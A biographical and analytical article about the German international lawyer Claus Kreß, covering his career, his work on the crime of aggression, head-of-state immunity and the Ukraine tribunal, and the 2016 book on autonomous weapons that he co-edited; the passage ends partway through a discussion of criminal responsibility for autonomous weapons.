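# Claus Kreß: career, scholarship and work on autonomous weapons

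## Education, government service and the Cologne chair

Claus Kreß (born in Cologne in 1966) is a German legal scholar at the University of Cologne, where he holds a chair in German and international criminal law and runs the Institute for International Peace and Security Law. He is known mainly for his work on the crime of aggression, which leaders commit when they plan, prepare, start or carry out a manifestly unlawful use of force by their state. He also co-edited a 2016 book on autonomous weapons.

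### Three bodies of law and two courts

The prohibition of the use of force, a rule of the UN Charter, allows states to use military force against one another only in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict (or international humanitarian law) governs how both sides conduct it, for instance whom they may target and how they must treat prisoners. It binds the defender as much as the attacker, so a state that is entitled to use force can still break the law in how it fights.

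International criminal law makes individuals punishable for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. An ordinary soldier who shoots a prisoner commits a war crime, but only people at the top of a state can commit aggression.

Two courts in The Hague apply parts of this law, and newspapers regularly confuse them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN court that decides disputes between states, and it does not try criminal cases. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created it. Its prosecution service is independent and, according to the ICC's *Office of the Prosecutor* page, pursues those who appear most responsible for the four crimes.

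Kreß has held posts at both the ICJ and the ICC, and both courts have dealt with the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. At the ICJ, The Gambia sued Myanmar. The IIMM, the UN body that gathers evidence of crimes in Myanmar, says in its summary *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) that the case concerned the responsibility of Myanmar's government, not the criminal liability of individuals. The ICC's separate investigation, called Bangladesh/Myanmar, can lead to charges only against individuals.

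### Education

Kreß began studying law at Cologne in October 1985, after military service in the German air force. The University of Cologne's *Curriculum Vitae Claus Kreß* shows an early interest in international law. He spent a year in Geneva from 1987 to 1988, studying at the university and the Graduate Institute for International Studies. He passed the first German state examination in 1991, then spent a year at Cambridge from 1992 to 1993 and earned a master's degree in law. In the summer of 1993 he also received a diploma in comparative law from Strasbourg. After the first state examination, German lawyers complete a practical traineeship and take a second. Kreß spent the last summer of his traineeship at Germany's mission to the United Nations in New York and passed the second examination in November 1995. He passed both examinations with distinction.

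Kreß received his doctorate in June 1994, with the highest grade. The University of Cologne's *Lebenslauf Claus Kreß* lists his dissertation, whose title translates roughly as the prohibition of force and the right of self-defence under the UN Charter where a state is involved in the violence of private persons. The Charter deals with force between states, but an armed group may carry out an attack while a government supplies, shelters or ignores it. The problem is to determine when the victim state may strike back, and against whom. Kreß began work on the dissertation in 1991, ten years before the attacks of 11 September 2001 made this a standard topic, and he has continued to study it. The university's *Kölner Rechtswissenschaftler Claus Kreß ist neues Mitglied der Leopoldina* (2024) still listed conflicts between states and non-state organisations first when describing his research.

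Kreß completed his habilitation in May 2004, ten years after his doctorate. The habilitation is a qualification above the doctorate that German universities have traditionally expected of future professors. He submitted a collection of writings on German criminal law, international criminal law and international criminal courts, and Cologne gave him the right to teach criminal law, criminal procedure, international criminal law and public international law.

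In German law faculties, criminal lawyers and international lawyers have separate chairs and careers. Kreß said in 2014 that combining the two fields had become very unusual in Germany during the 20th century, though the 19th had produced two eminent scholars who worked in both, Franz von Holtzendorff and Franz von Liszt. He hoped it would become easier again.

His main reason was that international criminal law belongs to both international law and criminal law, as its German name (*Völkerstrafrecht*, literally the criminal law of nations) implies. He thought a lawyer had to master both fields to handle it well, which meant developing a feel for the spirit of each over many years, more than an encyclopaedic knowledge of detail. He also thought that criminal law could help with questions of war and peace unrelated to putting anyone on trial, and gave two examples.

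One example was self-defence between states. German criminal law distinguishes between averting a danger by harming its source and averting it by harming an uninvolved third party, and it permits more in the first case. Kreß thought this distinction useful for work on the right of self-defence in international law. The subject of the dissertation suggests why, since a state that bombs an armed group on foreign soil must decide whether the host country is part of the danger or a bystander. The other example was human shields, civilians whom a warring party uses to protect a target. Here he recommended consulting criminal lawyers' work on people who are forced to do wrong.

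Borrowing of this kind can easily go wrong, since a state differs from an individual under attack. Kreß saw the risk of hasty analogies but held that a scholar who keeps the spirit of each discipline in view will avoid them. That answer is more a statement of confidence than a method, because it doesn't explain how to tell a good analogy from a hasty one.

### The Justice Ministry and the Rome conference

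Kreß was an official in the Federal Ministry of Justice from April 1996 to March 2000. He started in the section for the part of the criminal code that defines individual offences, went to Brussels as counsellor for European criminal law, and finished as deputy head of the section for public international law.

Kreß's most important assignment for his later career was a place in the German delegation to the 1998 Rome conference, where states negotiated the treaty for a permanent criminal court. They reached agreement in the night of 17 to 18 July, in the building of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Kreß has called that night a "cosmopolitan moment" that he would not want to have missed. But he found it hard to imagine the breakthrough without the temporary tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, set up by the Security Council a few years earlier. As late as 2014, he thought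 it too soon to tell whether international criminal courts would lastingly strengthen people's sense that the basic norms bind them.

The Rome Statute established the ICC and defined its crimes, but the Court also needed rules on matters such as handling evidence and protecting witnesses. A Preparatory Commission in New York negotiated these as the Rules of Procedure and Evidence, with Kreß as Germany's chief negotiator. He continued this kind of work from the university after leaving the ministry. In 2003 and 2004 he headed the drafting board for the Regulations of the Court, which cover its routine functioning, and in 2005 and 2006 he advised the Court's Presidency on the regulations for its Registry, the administrative arm.

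Germany also had to adapt its own law, because the ICC steps in only where states are unwilling or unable to prosecute, and German law at the time had no separate offence of crimes against humanity. The Ministry of Justice set up an expert group to draft a Code of Crimes under International Law, which would put the crimes of the Rome Statute into German law so that German courts could try them. Kreß was a member of the group in 2001 and 2002.

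From 2003 to 2017, Kreß was an academic member of the German delegations to the Assembly of States Parties, in which the ICC's member states meet, and he took part in the negotiations on the crime of aggression. He was a war crimes expert for the Prosecutor General of East Timor in 2001. In 2011 and 2012 he advised the Turkel Commission, the Israeli inquiry that followed the raid of 31 May 2010 on a flotilla bound for Gaza. He has sat on the German Red Cross's committee on international humanitarian law since 2010 and has been its deputy chair since 2022. He has also belonged to the expert groups behind the Tallinn Manuals on cyber operations.

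### The Cologne chair and institute

In December 2004 Kreß had offers of a chair from the universities of Regensburg and Cologne, and he accepted Cologne's. The post was then a chair for criminal law and criminal procedure. The university later renamed it to include European and international criminal law, the law of international security and the law of armed conflict, then shortened the title to its present form. From 2005 to 2021 he was managing director of the faculty's Institute of Criminal Law and Criminal Procedure.

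The Institute for International Peace and Security Law followed in 2012. That spring the Max Planck Society offered Kreß a directorship at its new institute in Luxembourg, with a department on international courts and tribunals. He declined so that he could build up the Cologne institute, as the University of Cologne reported in *Ehrung für Kölner Straf- und Völkerrechtler* (2012). German lawyers call the institute's field *Friedenssicherungsrecht*, the law of securing peace. Kreß uses the term broadly to include the law on the use of force between states, the law of armed conflict and the criminal law that supports both. His own research covers cross-border armed conflicts, the legal concepts of aggression and genocide, and the tension between international criminal law and the immunity of state officials. He also edits the book series Cologne Studies in International Peace and Security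 Law.

In 2024 he founded a second body, the Cologne Center for Advanced Studies in International History and Law, with the historian Fabian Klose and the legal scholar Angelika Nußberger.

By then he had more than 200 publications, according to Just Security's author page, *Claus Kress*. He had held visiting positions at Columbia, Kyoto, Melbourne and the Sorbonne, among others, and in 2018 he was Francis Lieber Scholar at West Point, the US military academy. The North Rhine-Westphalian Academy of Sciences and Arts elected him in 2012. He received the M.C. Bassiouni Justice Award in 2014 and honorary doctorates from the universities of Huánuco in Peru and Tbilisi in Georgia in 2017. He had advised Georgia in 2003 on its law implementing the Rome Statute. In November 2024 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, elected him to its section for cultural studies, which also includes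 lawyers.

### Judge ad hoc at the International Court of Justice

The ICJ has 15 permanent judges. A state that is party to a case and has no national among them may appoint a judge for that case, who need not be its national. This judge ad hoc takes part in the decision on equal terms with the permanent judges, according to the University of Cologne's *International law expert Claus Kreß appointed ad hoc judge*. In The Gambia v. Myanmar, both states appointed one in 2019. The Gambia chose Navanethem Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Myanmar chose Kreß.

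As a judge ad hoc, Kreß served as a member of the court and did not represent Myanmar. In January 2020 he joined the unanimous order that required Myanmar to protect the Rohingya while the case went on.

The hearings on the substance ran from 12 to 29 January 2026, with three witnesses and one expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar, according to the IIMM's *ICJ* page on the case. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya during a military operation in 2017, as ABC News reported in *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The ICJ had never before condemned a state for genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The judgment cannot be appealed and ends the proceedings, as Human Rights Watch explained beforehand in *International Court of Justice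 Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Because a judge ad hoc sits for a single case, the judgment also ends Kreß's work on this bench after almost seven years.

### Special adviser at the International Criminal Court

On 17 September 2021, Karim Khan, then the ICC's Prosecutor, appointed 17 special advisers. The ICC's announcement lists Kreß as special adviser on the crime of aggression. In the University of Cologne's *Claus Kress appointed as Special Adviser to the Prosecutor* (2021), Kreß connected this new portfolio with the Court's only recently acquired power to try that crime. A month later Khan added three more advisers, and the ICC (2021) described the aim as a network of experts from different parts of the world who would strengthen the prosecution in their specialities. The advisers only give advice, and the prosecution decides whether to investigate or charge.

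On 24 July 2026 the ICC's member states removed Khan as chief prosecutor over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies, as Dockery and Sinico reported in *ICC votes to dismiss Chief Prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). In the secret ballot, 82 of the 125 members voted for removal, according to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026). Joachim Frank reported in the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* article *Chefankläger in Den Haag abgesetzt* that Kreß, who owed the advisory post to Khan, was relieved at the outcome.

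The two Deputy Prosecutors, Mame Mandiaye Niang and Nazhat Shameem Khan, have led the office since, and the member states plan to elect a new Prosecutor in December 2027, according to the ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election*. In October 2026 the same Cologne newspaper reported that Kreß would advise the prosecution on aggression for a further term. The evidence for this second appointment is weaker than for the first because it comes from Frank's article, *Kölner Völkerrechtler Claus Kreß erneut zum Sonderberater in Den Haag berufen*, and not from an announcement by the Court. Kreß told the paper that he also saw the appointment as a sign of solidarity, presumably with the ICC, which has come under sanctions as an institution. The member states' executive committee condemned those sanctions in the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States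 Parties regrets sanctions*.

Kreß also gave the keynote address at the Nuremberg Forum on 7 October, in the courtroom where the Allies had tried the German leadership after the Second World War. He spoke about the current situation of the crime of aggression, according to the subtitle of the published text, *80 Years After Nuremberg’s Foundational Moment* (Kreß, 2026).

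## The crime of aggression and the limits of immunity

Kreß's first book, published in 1995, was his 388-page dissertation on self-defence against private violence involving another state. More than twenty years later, he still treated the right to use force against armed groups abroad as unsettled. In *On the Activation of ICC Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression* (2018), he counted it among the questions that a criminal court should leave alone. He did not think that every appeal to counter-terrorism deserved this caution. When Turkey invaded northern Syria in early 2018, it told the UN that it was acting in self-defence. Kreß objected that Turkey had offered almost no facts to support the claim. He also called its reference to a general "responsibility" to fight terrorism dangerously vague, because no such responsibility allows a state to use force in another country without its consent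 or a Security Council mandate.

Most of his best-known work since then concerns aggression. With Stefan Barriga, a legal adviser to Liechtenstein's UN ambassador, he edited the records of the negotiations on the crime (835 pages, 2012) and a two-volume commentary on it (1,583 pages, 2017), according to Kreß's *List of Publications* (2024). His own chapter in the commentary, on what a state must do before its leaders can be guilty, is more than 150 pages long. A 2010 article with Leonie von Holtzendorff on the Kampala compromise later appeared in eight more languages.

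### The definition in Article 8 bis

States took more than sixty years after the Nuremberg judgment of 1946 to agree on a definition of the crime of aggression. The Rome Statute of 1998 listed aggression among the ICC's crimes, but the court could not try it until states had defined it. Negotiators agreed on a draft by consensus in 2009, and the ICC's members adopted it the next year at a conference in Kampala, Uganda, as Article 8 bis of the Statute.

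The definition limits the crime to leaders, meaning people with real power over a state's political or military action. They must plan or carry out an act of aggression, which is the use of armed force by one state against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another. The drafters of Article 8 bis took its list of such acts from a 1974 UN General Assembly resolution. The list includes invasion, bombardment and blockade. It also covers a state that sends armed bands or is substantially involved in sending them, which is close to the subject of the 1995 book.

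A conviction also requires that the act of aggression be a manifest violation of the UN Charter by its "character, gravity and scale". In the 2018 essay, Kreß called this requirement the key to agreement and read two thresholds into it. Gravity and scale set a quantitative threshold, which would exclude a border skirmish. Kreß puts more stress on the qualitative threshold set by character, which requires the use of force to be unambiguously unlawful. The prohibition of force has an undisputed core surrounded by a grey area where states disagree about policy as much as law. Kreß places that whole area outside the crime. His examples are self-defence against an attack that has not yet happened, self-defence against armed groups abroad, and humanitarian intervention. The 2017 chapter analyses each of them.

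The full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is an easy case under this test. Russia's leaders ordered a large army into a neighbouring country, and the gravity and scale of the attack are beyond argument. Russia claimed self-defence, but such a claim doesn't by itself move a case into the grey area, as Kreß's criticism of Turkey shows. In his Nuremberg lecture *The Ukraine War and the Crime of Aggression*, Kreß (2023) found that the invasion met the definition and that President Putin and some other Russian leaders were under suspicion of the crime.

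NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 is a harder case. NATO had no Security Council mandate and said it was averting a humanitarian catastrophe in Kosovo. If Article 8 bis had been in force, a prosecutor could have shown that leaders ordered the bombing of another state, and could have made a fair case on gravity and scale after eleven weeks of air strikes. On Kreß's reading, the prosecution would still have failed on character, because states and lawyers genuinely disagree about whether force can be lawful in such an emergency. That result would leave open whether the bombing was lawful, which would not be for the ICC to decide.

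The weak point of this reading is the word "genuinely". Governments that want to use force can find lawyers to defend it, and a powerful state's repeated arguments may help to create the uncertainty that protects its leaders. Kreß doesn't accept every such argument. In the 2023 lecture, he listed the 2003 invasion of Iraq among the cases that would have warranted an investigation for aggression, although the United States and Britain had offered a legal justification. But he gave no test for distinguishing Iraq from Kosovo. He conceded that nobody can guarantee that prosecutors and judges will stay out of the grey area, and he asked states to place some trust in them.

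### Kampala and the quarrel over jurisdiction

Kreß helped to negotiate the text that he interprets. He was one of three sub-coordinators in the working group that drafted the definition, and at Kampala in 2010 he was acting focal point for what his *Curriculum Vitae* calls "certain understandings" on the crime. These were agreed notes on how to read the definition. The United States, which is not an ICC member, had returned to the talks late and wanted the conference to adopt them. Germany ran the consultations on the notes, and the last open point was resolved only after an exchange between the American and Iranian delegations. Under one of the understandings, none of the three components (character, gravity and scale) can make a violation manifest on its own. This supports Kreß's view that sheer scale cannot make up for doubtful illegality.

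It was harder to agree on who could start a case. The permanent members of the Security Council wanted the Council to control all prosecutions for aggression, but they did not get this. If the Council refers a situation, the Court can act against the leaders of any state. Without a referral, a member state or the Prosecutor can start a case, but the Court then has no jurisdiction over aggression by a state outside the Rome Statute. This exclusion does not apply to the other three crimes, which is why the ICC could issue a warrant against Putin for war crimes in Ukraine but cannot issue one for starting the war.

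Kampala also left it disputed whether the ICC can prosecute aggression when one member state attacks another and only the victim has ratified the Kampala amendments. On the restrictive view it cannot, because the Rome Statute protects members that have not accepted an amendment on crimes from its effects, and other states cannot take away that treaty right without the member's consent. On the permissive view the victim's ratification is enough, unless the attacker has formally opted out beforehand. Its supporters relied on a clause in the original Statute that let members set special conditions for aggression, and they argued that these conditions displaced the general rule on amendments.

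In a March 2017 paper, Canada, Colombia, France, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom set out the restrictive view. Liechtenstein, Argentina, Botswana, Samoa, Slovenia and Switzerland responded by defending the permissive view, and Kreß agreed with them. The matter was urgent because the Kampala conference had postponed the Court's jurisdiction over aggression until thirty states had ratified and the members had made a further decision, which they could do only after 1 January 2017.

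That decision was due at the members' meeting in New York in December 2017. Kreß attended as an adviser to the German delegation and drafted a compromise with the international lawyer Dapo Akande, who held the opposite view. Any state that declared its belief in the restrictive view would automatically count as having opted out. Both camps could then keep their legal positions, and worried governments would be protected even if the judges later preferred the permissive view. Delegates called the draft the "Non-German Non-Paper" because Germany had passed it on without adopting it.

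France and Britain refused this and every similar offer. They wanted all members to endorse the restrictive view, and shortly after midnight on 15 December the members adopted a resolution that did so. It gave the Court power over aggression from 17 July 2018 but confirmed that, without a Security Council referral, this power would not cover nationals or territory of members that had not ratified the amendments. In return, the other side received a paragraph on the independence of the judges. The deal nearly failed because France wanted to move that paragraph to the preamble.

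In the 2018 essay, Kreß described this as close to an "unconditional surrender" and still defended it. A permanent court could now try leaders for aggression for the first time, and he thought the lost legal point almost insignificant by comparison. His defence of the permissive view is less convincing where he takes the other side's evident fear of a judicial ruling as proof of how strong the permissive arguments were. A government may well insist on certainty about even a small risk when its own ministers could be the defendants. Liechtenstein still maintained that the judges must apply the Kampala text as written, so the dispute could return if a suitable case reached them.

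### The Al-Bashir case

Even a court with jurisdiction may find that the suspect has immunity. Under international law, a head of state has personal immunity, or immunity *ratione personae*, from the criminal courts of other countries while in office, whatever the accusation. This matters especially for aggression, since the suspects are likely to include people who have this immunity. In the Arrest Warrant case of 2002, the ICJ upheld the immunity before national courts but added that "certain international criminal courts" might try such a person.

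Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, became the test case. Sudan was not an ICC member, but the Security Council had referred the violence in Darfur to the Court in 2005 through Resolution 1593. The Court issued a warrant for al-Bashir's arrest in 2009. He later visited Jordan, an ICC member, which did not arrest him. In December 2017 an ICC chamber found that Jordan had breached its duty to cooperate, and Jordan appealed.

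The case depended on two articles of the Rome Statute. Under Article 27, immunity does not bar the Court's jurisdiction. Under Article 98, the Court may not ask a state to surrender someone if that would force that state to violate another country's immunity. Jordan's lawyers argued that Article 27 applied only once a defendant stood before the Court, and that Article 98 governed everything outside the courtroom, as International Justice Monitor reported in *Jordan Says Pre-Trial Chamber Was Wrong* (2018).

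The Appeals Chamber invited law professors to give their views, and Kreß applied with assistance from Erin Pobjie. Kreß (2018), in *Request for Leave to Submit Observations on the Merits*, gave two independent reasons why Jordan should have made the arrest. First, he argued that customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, contains an exception to personal immunity for international criminal courts. He traced this exception from the Nuremberg Charter to the cases against Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia and Charles Taylor of Liberia. Second, he argued that the Security Council had removed any remaining immunity. Resolution 1593 obliged Sudan to cooperate fully with the Court, which put Sudan in much the same position as a member, and Article 27 bars members from pleading immunity. Kreß added that Article 27 had to cover arrests by states as well, or it would achieve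 very little.

On 6 May 2019 the Appeals Chamber unanimously rejected the immunity claim and accepted both routes. It did not refer Jordan to the ICC's members or the Security Council for sanction, as JusticeInfo's *Al-Bashir* noted. The Security Council route helps only where the Council has acted, while the customary route could reach the leaders of any non-member. Kreß (2019), in *Preliminary Observations on the ICC Appeals Chamber’s Judgment of 6 May 2019*, mentioned allegations against Myanmar and against US officials in Afghanistan as cases where the customary route could matter.

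Kreß agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. The judges had said that nobody needed to prove an exception for international courts, because immunity had never extended to them, and that anyone who claimed immunity had to prove it. Kreß called this thought-provoking and left the question open. His own argument had been narrower. He had argued that once an exception exists, it also covers the arrest, unless a contrary rule has emerged.

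The evidence for the exception is open to challenge. Many of the historical documents may show only that leaders can be criminally responsible, or that they lose protection for official acts, and neither point settles whether a court may try them while they are in office. Kreß acknowledged this but replied that all the material can also be read as allowing such trials, and that this reading better fits the development of international criminal justice. After the First World War, for instance, France and Britain wanted a court that could try even incumbent heads of state. His reply makes the rule plausible, but it is weaker support than one might want for a rule of customary law, which should rest on what states have accepted rather than on the most attractive reading of ambiguous documents.

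Jordan's more practical objection was that even if the ICC may try a president, Jordanian police would make the arrest, so one state would still be using its power against another's head of state. Kreß sided with the judges, who held that a state carrying out an ICC request acts for the Court and doesn't exercise its own criminal jurisdiction. However, he noticed that when four of the judges listed the situations to which this applied, they left out cases against a non-member state's leader without a Security Council referral, although their reasoning covered them.

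His main reservation concerned which courts can override immunity. The judges defined an international court as one that acts at the behest of two or more states. Taken literally, this would let France and Germany set up a court together and put a third country's president on trial, which neither could do alone. Kreß did not believe states had ever accepted this. He limited the exception to courts that try crimes under general customary law, and he excluded bilateral and regional courts even if they try such crimes. In his view, states gave up immunity only before courts that look objective enough to rule out a politically motivated prosecution by a powerful neighbour.

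Other lawyers reject the customary route. 9BR Chambers argued in a 2019 communication to the ICC that an international court needs the consent of the state concerned unless the Security Council has stepped in. The underlying dispute is about where such courts get their authority. Schophaus (2026), in *A Significant Precedent*, contrasts the theory that states delegate their own powers to a court with the theory of a *ius puniendi*, a right to punish that belongs to the international community. Kreß's argument relies on the second. If the community holds the right, a state's refusal to join a treaty cannot shield its leaders. But Kreß also thinks that national courts act for the community when they try these crimes, and personal immunity still applies there. The *ius puniendi* alone therefore can't explain the exception for international courts, so his argument must also rely heavily on their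 perceived objectivity.

### Ukraine, the special tribunal and the Nuremberg keynote

Kreß took a firm position on the war in Ukraine from the start. In 2022, a German law journal published an interview with him under the headline "It would be lawful to directly use force in defence of Ukraine" (as translated in his publication list). The ICC could investigate war crimes in Ukraine but not Russia's aggression, because Russia is not a member of the court and can veto a Security Council referral.

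One German judge had called this gap a "luxury problem". Kreß answered in the 2023 lecture that the law of armed conflict allows soldiers on both sides to kill enemy soldiers and tolerates civilian deaths that are unavoidable and not excessive in an attack on a military target. Countless Ukrainians have therefore died in ways that are not war crimes, and only a charge of aggression can hold Russia's leaders responsible for those deaths. This is probably his best argument for treating aggression as an offence against people as well as borders.

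Kreß wanted a special tribunal based on a treaty between Ukraine and the UN, which the General Assembly would request. The G7 governments preferred a Ukrainian court with international elements. Kreß replied that such a court would require a change to Ukraine's constitution, and that its judges would be less likely to set aside Putin's immunity.

Neither plan prevailed. Ukraine founded the tribunal in 2025 through an agreement with the Council of Europe, a regional organisation. Manke (2026), in *Realities of War, Ideals of Law*, describes it as neither purely international, purely domestic nor hybrid. Anderson (2026), in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”*, writes that 36 states and the EU created it in May 2026, with many issues still to settle. In November, according to Manke, it still lacked a framework for governance and financing.

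This outcome is hard to reconcile with Kreß's position in the Al-Bashir case. If regional courts cannot override personal immunity, a tribunal with these origins has a weak claim to try a sitting Russian president, and its supporters would have to show that it represents more than Europe. The tribunal's statute avoids a direct conflict by suspending proceedings against a president, prime minister or foreign minister who is still in office.

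Critics also object that the tribunal covers only one war. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *Crime of Aggression Negotiations Blocked by France, the United Kingdom, and Canada* (2025) called it a step backwards, because states had created the ICC to move away from courts for single conflicts. Kreß had addressed this objection in 2023. Past failures to prosecute aggression didn't trouble him much, since an objection based on them would have ruled out Nuremberg too. He was more worried about the future, and he accepted the tribunal only as a step towards an ICC that could try aggression on the same terms as its other crimes.

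States have not taken that second step. In July 2025 the ICC's members considered an amendment from Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu that would have harmonised the rules. Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were among its opponents, and the members postponed it to a special session in 2029, according to PGA, a network of parliamentarians. By July 2025, 49 of the 125 members had ratified the Kampala amendments and the Court had opened no investigations into aggression, the American Society of International Law reported. Kreß has kept up the campaign. He spoke to the members' working group in April 2026, according to GIPA, an institute for the prevention of aggression to which he belongs. In June he urged the British government to support stronger accountability for the crime.

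In his Nuremberg keynote on 7 October 2026, Kreß traced the same problem back to the breakthrough of 1946, which he said had involved selective justice. There were ample reasons to charge Stalin and his closest associates with aggression against Poland, the Baltic states and Finland, but the tribunal included Soviet judges. Kreß still saw value in the trial. He cited the example of the American chief prosecutor, Robert Jackson, who could not apply the principle to the victors and so declared at the opening that it must bind them in future.

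Supporters of the special tribunal can likewise argue today that an imperfect court may establish a rule for everyone. But Jackson's successors have been slow to follow that rule. GIPA's *Our purpose* records that three weeks after the keynote, France and the United Kingdom co-organised a UN panel on the victims of the aggression against Ukraine. Both had opposed the amendment that would let the ICC hear such cases in future.

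## The 2016 book on autonomous weapons and Kreß's part in it

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* contrasts it with a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets a person has chosen. Taken literally, the definition covers some old equipment. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, applies it to the anti-personnel landmine, which reacts to weight or movement, and to Phalanx, which American warships use to shoot down incoming missiles.

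Most of the legal debate about autonomous weapons concerns a machine that could tell soldiers from civilians in a crowded town and apply the law of armed conflict. Kreß was one of five editors of a book on the subject, published by Cambridge University Press in 2016. According to the book's description, such weapons did not yet exist, though many people claimed they were coming.

### The workshop and the editors

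*Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy* grew out of a research workshop on 24 and 25 April 2014 at the European University Institute, outside Florence. The Thyssen Foundation provided the core funding, and the institute gave further support. Kreß edited the book with two international lawyers, Nehal Bhuta of the European University Institute and Robin Geiß of Glasgow, the criminal lawyer Susanne Beck of Hanover, and Hin-Yan Liu of Copenhagen.

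The book has fifteen chapters, by lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and sociologists of science. Kreß is the only one of its five editors with no text in it beyond the acknowledgements, which all five share. Bhuta co-wrote a chapter on the regulation of risk, Liu wrote one on responsibility, and Bhuta, Beck and Geiß signed the conclusion.

Editors can shape a book by choosing its authors and commenting on drafts. But the five editors thanked their funders and staff jointly, without saying which of them had done what. Readers also cannot infer Kreß's opinion of autonomous weapons from the chapters, because some of them contradict each other.

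### Discretion against compliance

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the weapons are lawful at all. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) say in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* that they are not, while Corn says they can be.

Lieblich and Benvenisti were dissatisfied with both of the usual positions. One is that the weapons should be judged by their results, so armies should welcome a machine that spares more civilians than soldiers do. The other is that a machine should not kill people however good its results, often because this would violate their dignity. Dignity is prominent in the book. Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote the opening chapter on "living a dignified life and dying a dignified death", and the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher examined whether autonomous weapons threaten human dignity.

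Lieblich (2016) argued against both positions at a meeting of experts in Geneva, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*. In Lieblich's view, arguments from results depend on guesses about future technology, which an opponent can always answer with different guesses. Arguments from dignity commit their supporters to accepting more deaths just to keep a machine out of the process, and they don't explain why ideas such as due process should apply in war.

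Lieblich and Benvenisti draw their alternative from administrative law, which governs how officials use power over individuals. Lawyers once saw war as a contest between whole nations, in which civilians had to expect hardship because they belonged to the enemy. Lieblich argued that most wars today set a state against an armed group in a failing state or territory, where the attacker is often the only party able to protect civilians. The attacker exercises power over them much as a public authority does, so it owes them some of the same duties. One is to consider each case as it arises rather than fix the answer in advance. Lieblich found a similar idea in the law of armed conflict, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians.

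On this view, a state that sends out a programmed weapon has made its decision in advance. Someone must be able to reconsider an attack until the last moment before firing, and a machine following instructions written long before cannot do that. Defenders of the weapons reply that the programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the instructions. Lieblich thinks this reply only restates the problem, because the programmers exercised that discretion too early.

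Pointing to the commander who launches the weapon doesn't help either. A commander who cannot predict what it will do has not decided on the attack that follows. If the commander can predict its behaviour exactly, Lieblich thought, the weapon must be too simple to apply the law's complex standards. And if people can adjust the weapon until the last minute, it may not be autonomous.

The claim about simple weapons is the weakest step in the argument. Phalanx cannot tell a friend from an enemy, but Corn observes that almost nothing except an attacking missile approaches a warship low and fast over the sea. A simple weapon can comply with the law if people use it only where no difficult question will come up. Lieblich considered deserts and the open sea, but replied that the law protects enemy soldiers who are out of action, so somebody must still judge whether a particular soldier is. This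 is a good reply for human targets, but it doesn't apply to missiles. Lieblich also acknowledged that the argument holds only as long as machines lack real discretion.

Corn argues that soldiers are already autonomous weapons systems. Nobody can guarantee what they will do in battle, but the law lets armies deploy them because training and command make it likely that they will follow the rules. Corn would likewise allow an autonomous weapon, but only if there is good evidence that it will comply with the law at least as reliably as a well-trained soldier. Corn thinks that banning weapons that could pass this test would damage the law's credibility with the armed forces, which have to apply it.

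The comparison with soldiers breaks down at one point, and Corn builds the rest of the chapter on it. A commander continues to influence soldiers after their basic training, through orders, discipline and example. No commander can do this with a machine, so the safeguards have to come earlier, while the military is developing and buying it. Corn wants three of them:

- The military should define exactly what the weapon is for, such as suppressing enemy air defences, and where it may be used.
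- National standards should demand more confidence in the machine's compliance than armies demand in a soldier's.
- Lawyers who understand the technology should review the weapon before anyone uses it. A 1977 treaty already requires legal review of new weapons, but Corn found that very few states had a robust programme for it.

Corn defended the higher standard partly by arguing that experts can find faults in software more reliably than officers can find them in people. That now looks optimistic because, as Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, machine-learning systems give no explanation for their output, which makes their faults hard to find.

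Both chapters accept that a field commander has little influence over an autonomous weapon after launch. They disagree about whether a judgment made in advance, for a whole class of situations, can replace a judgment about the people the weapon eventually attacks. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) gave another reason to doubt that it can. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a human can show mercy where the rules would allow a killing. A machine might lack that capacity even if it followed every rule better than a soldier.

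### A commander, a convoy and a bus

The responsibility gap is the claim that an autonomous weapon can cause unlawful harm for which no person can be held criminally liable. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) credits the classic statement of this claim to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can punish a machine, and that punishing the officer who sent it may mean punishing them for events beyond their control.

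*Autonomous weapons systems: new frameworks for individual responsibility* (Jain, 2016) is the book's most detailed treatment of the problem in criminal law. Following Heyns, Jain says the people who might be liable include programmers, manufacturers, sellers, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and the politicians who authorise it. The commander is the most obvious suspect, but an example shows how hard a conviction could be.

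Suppose a commander sends an autonomous system to destroy a convoy of armoured vehicles. The system classifies a civilian bus on the same road as a troop carrier and destroys it, killing the passengers.

Intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the usual mental element for crimes before the ICC is intent and knowledge. The commander must have meant to cause the deaths on the bus or have been aware that they would occur in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness, or consciously taking a serious risk, is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) calls this threshold narrow and increasingly ill-suited to autonomous military operations.

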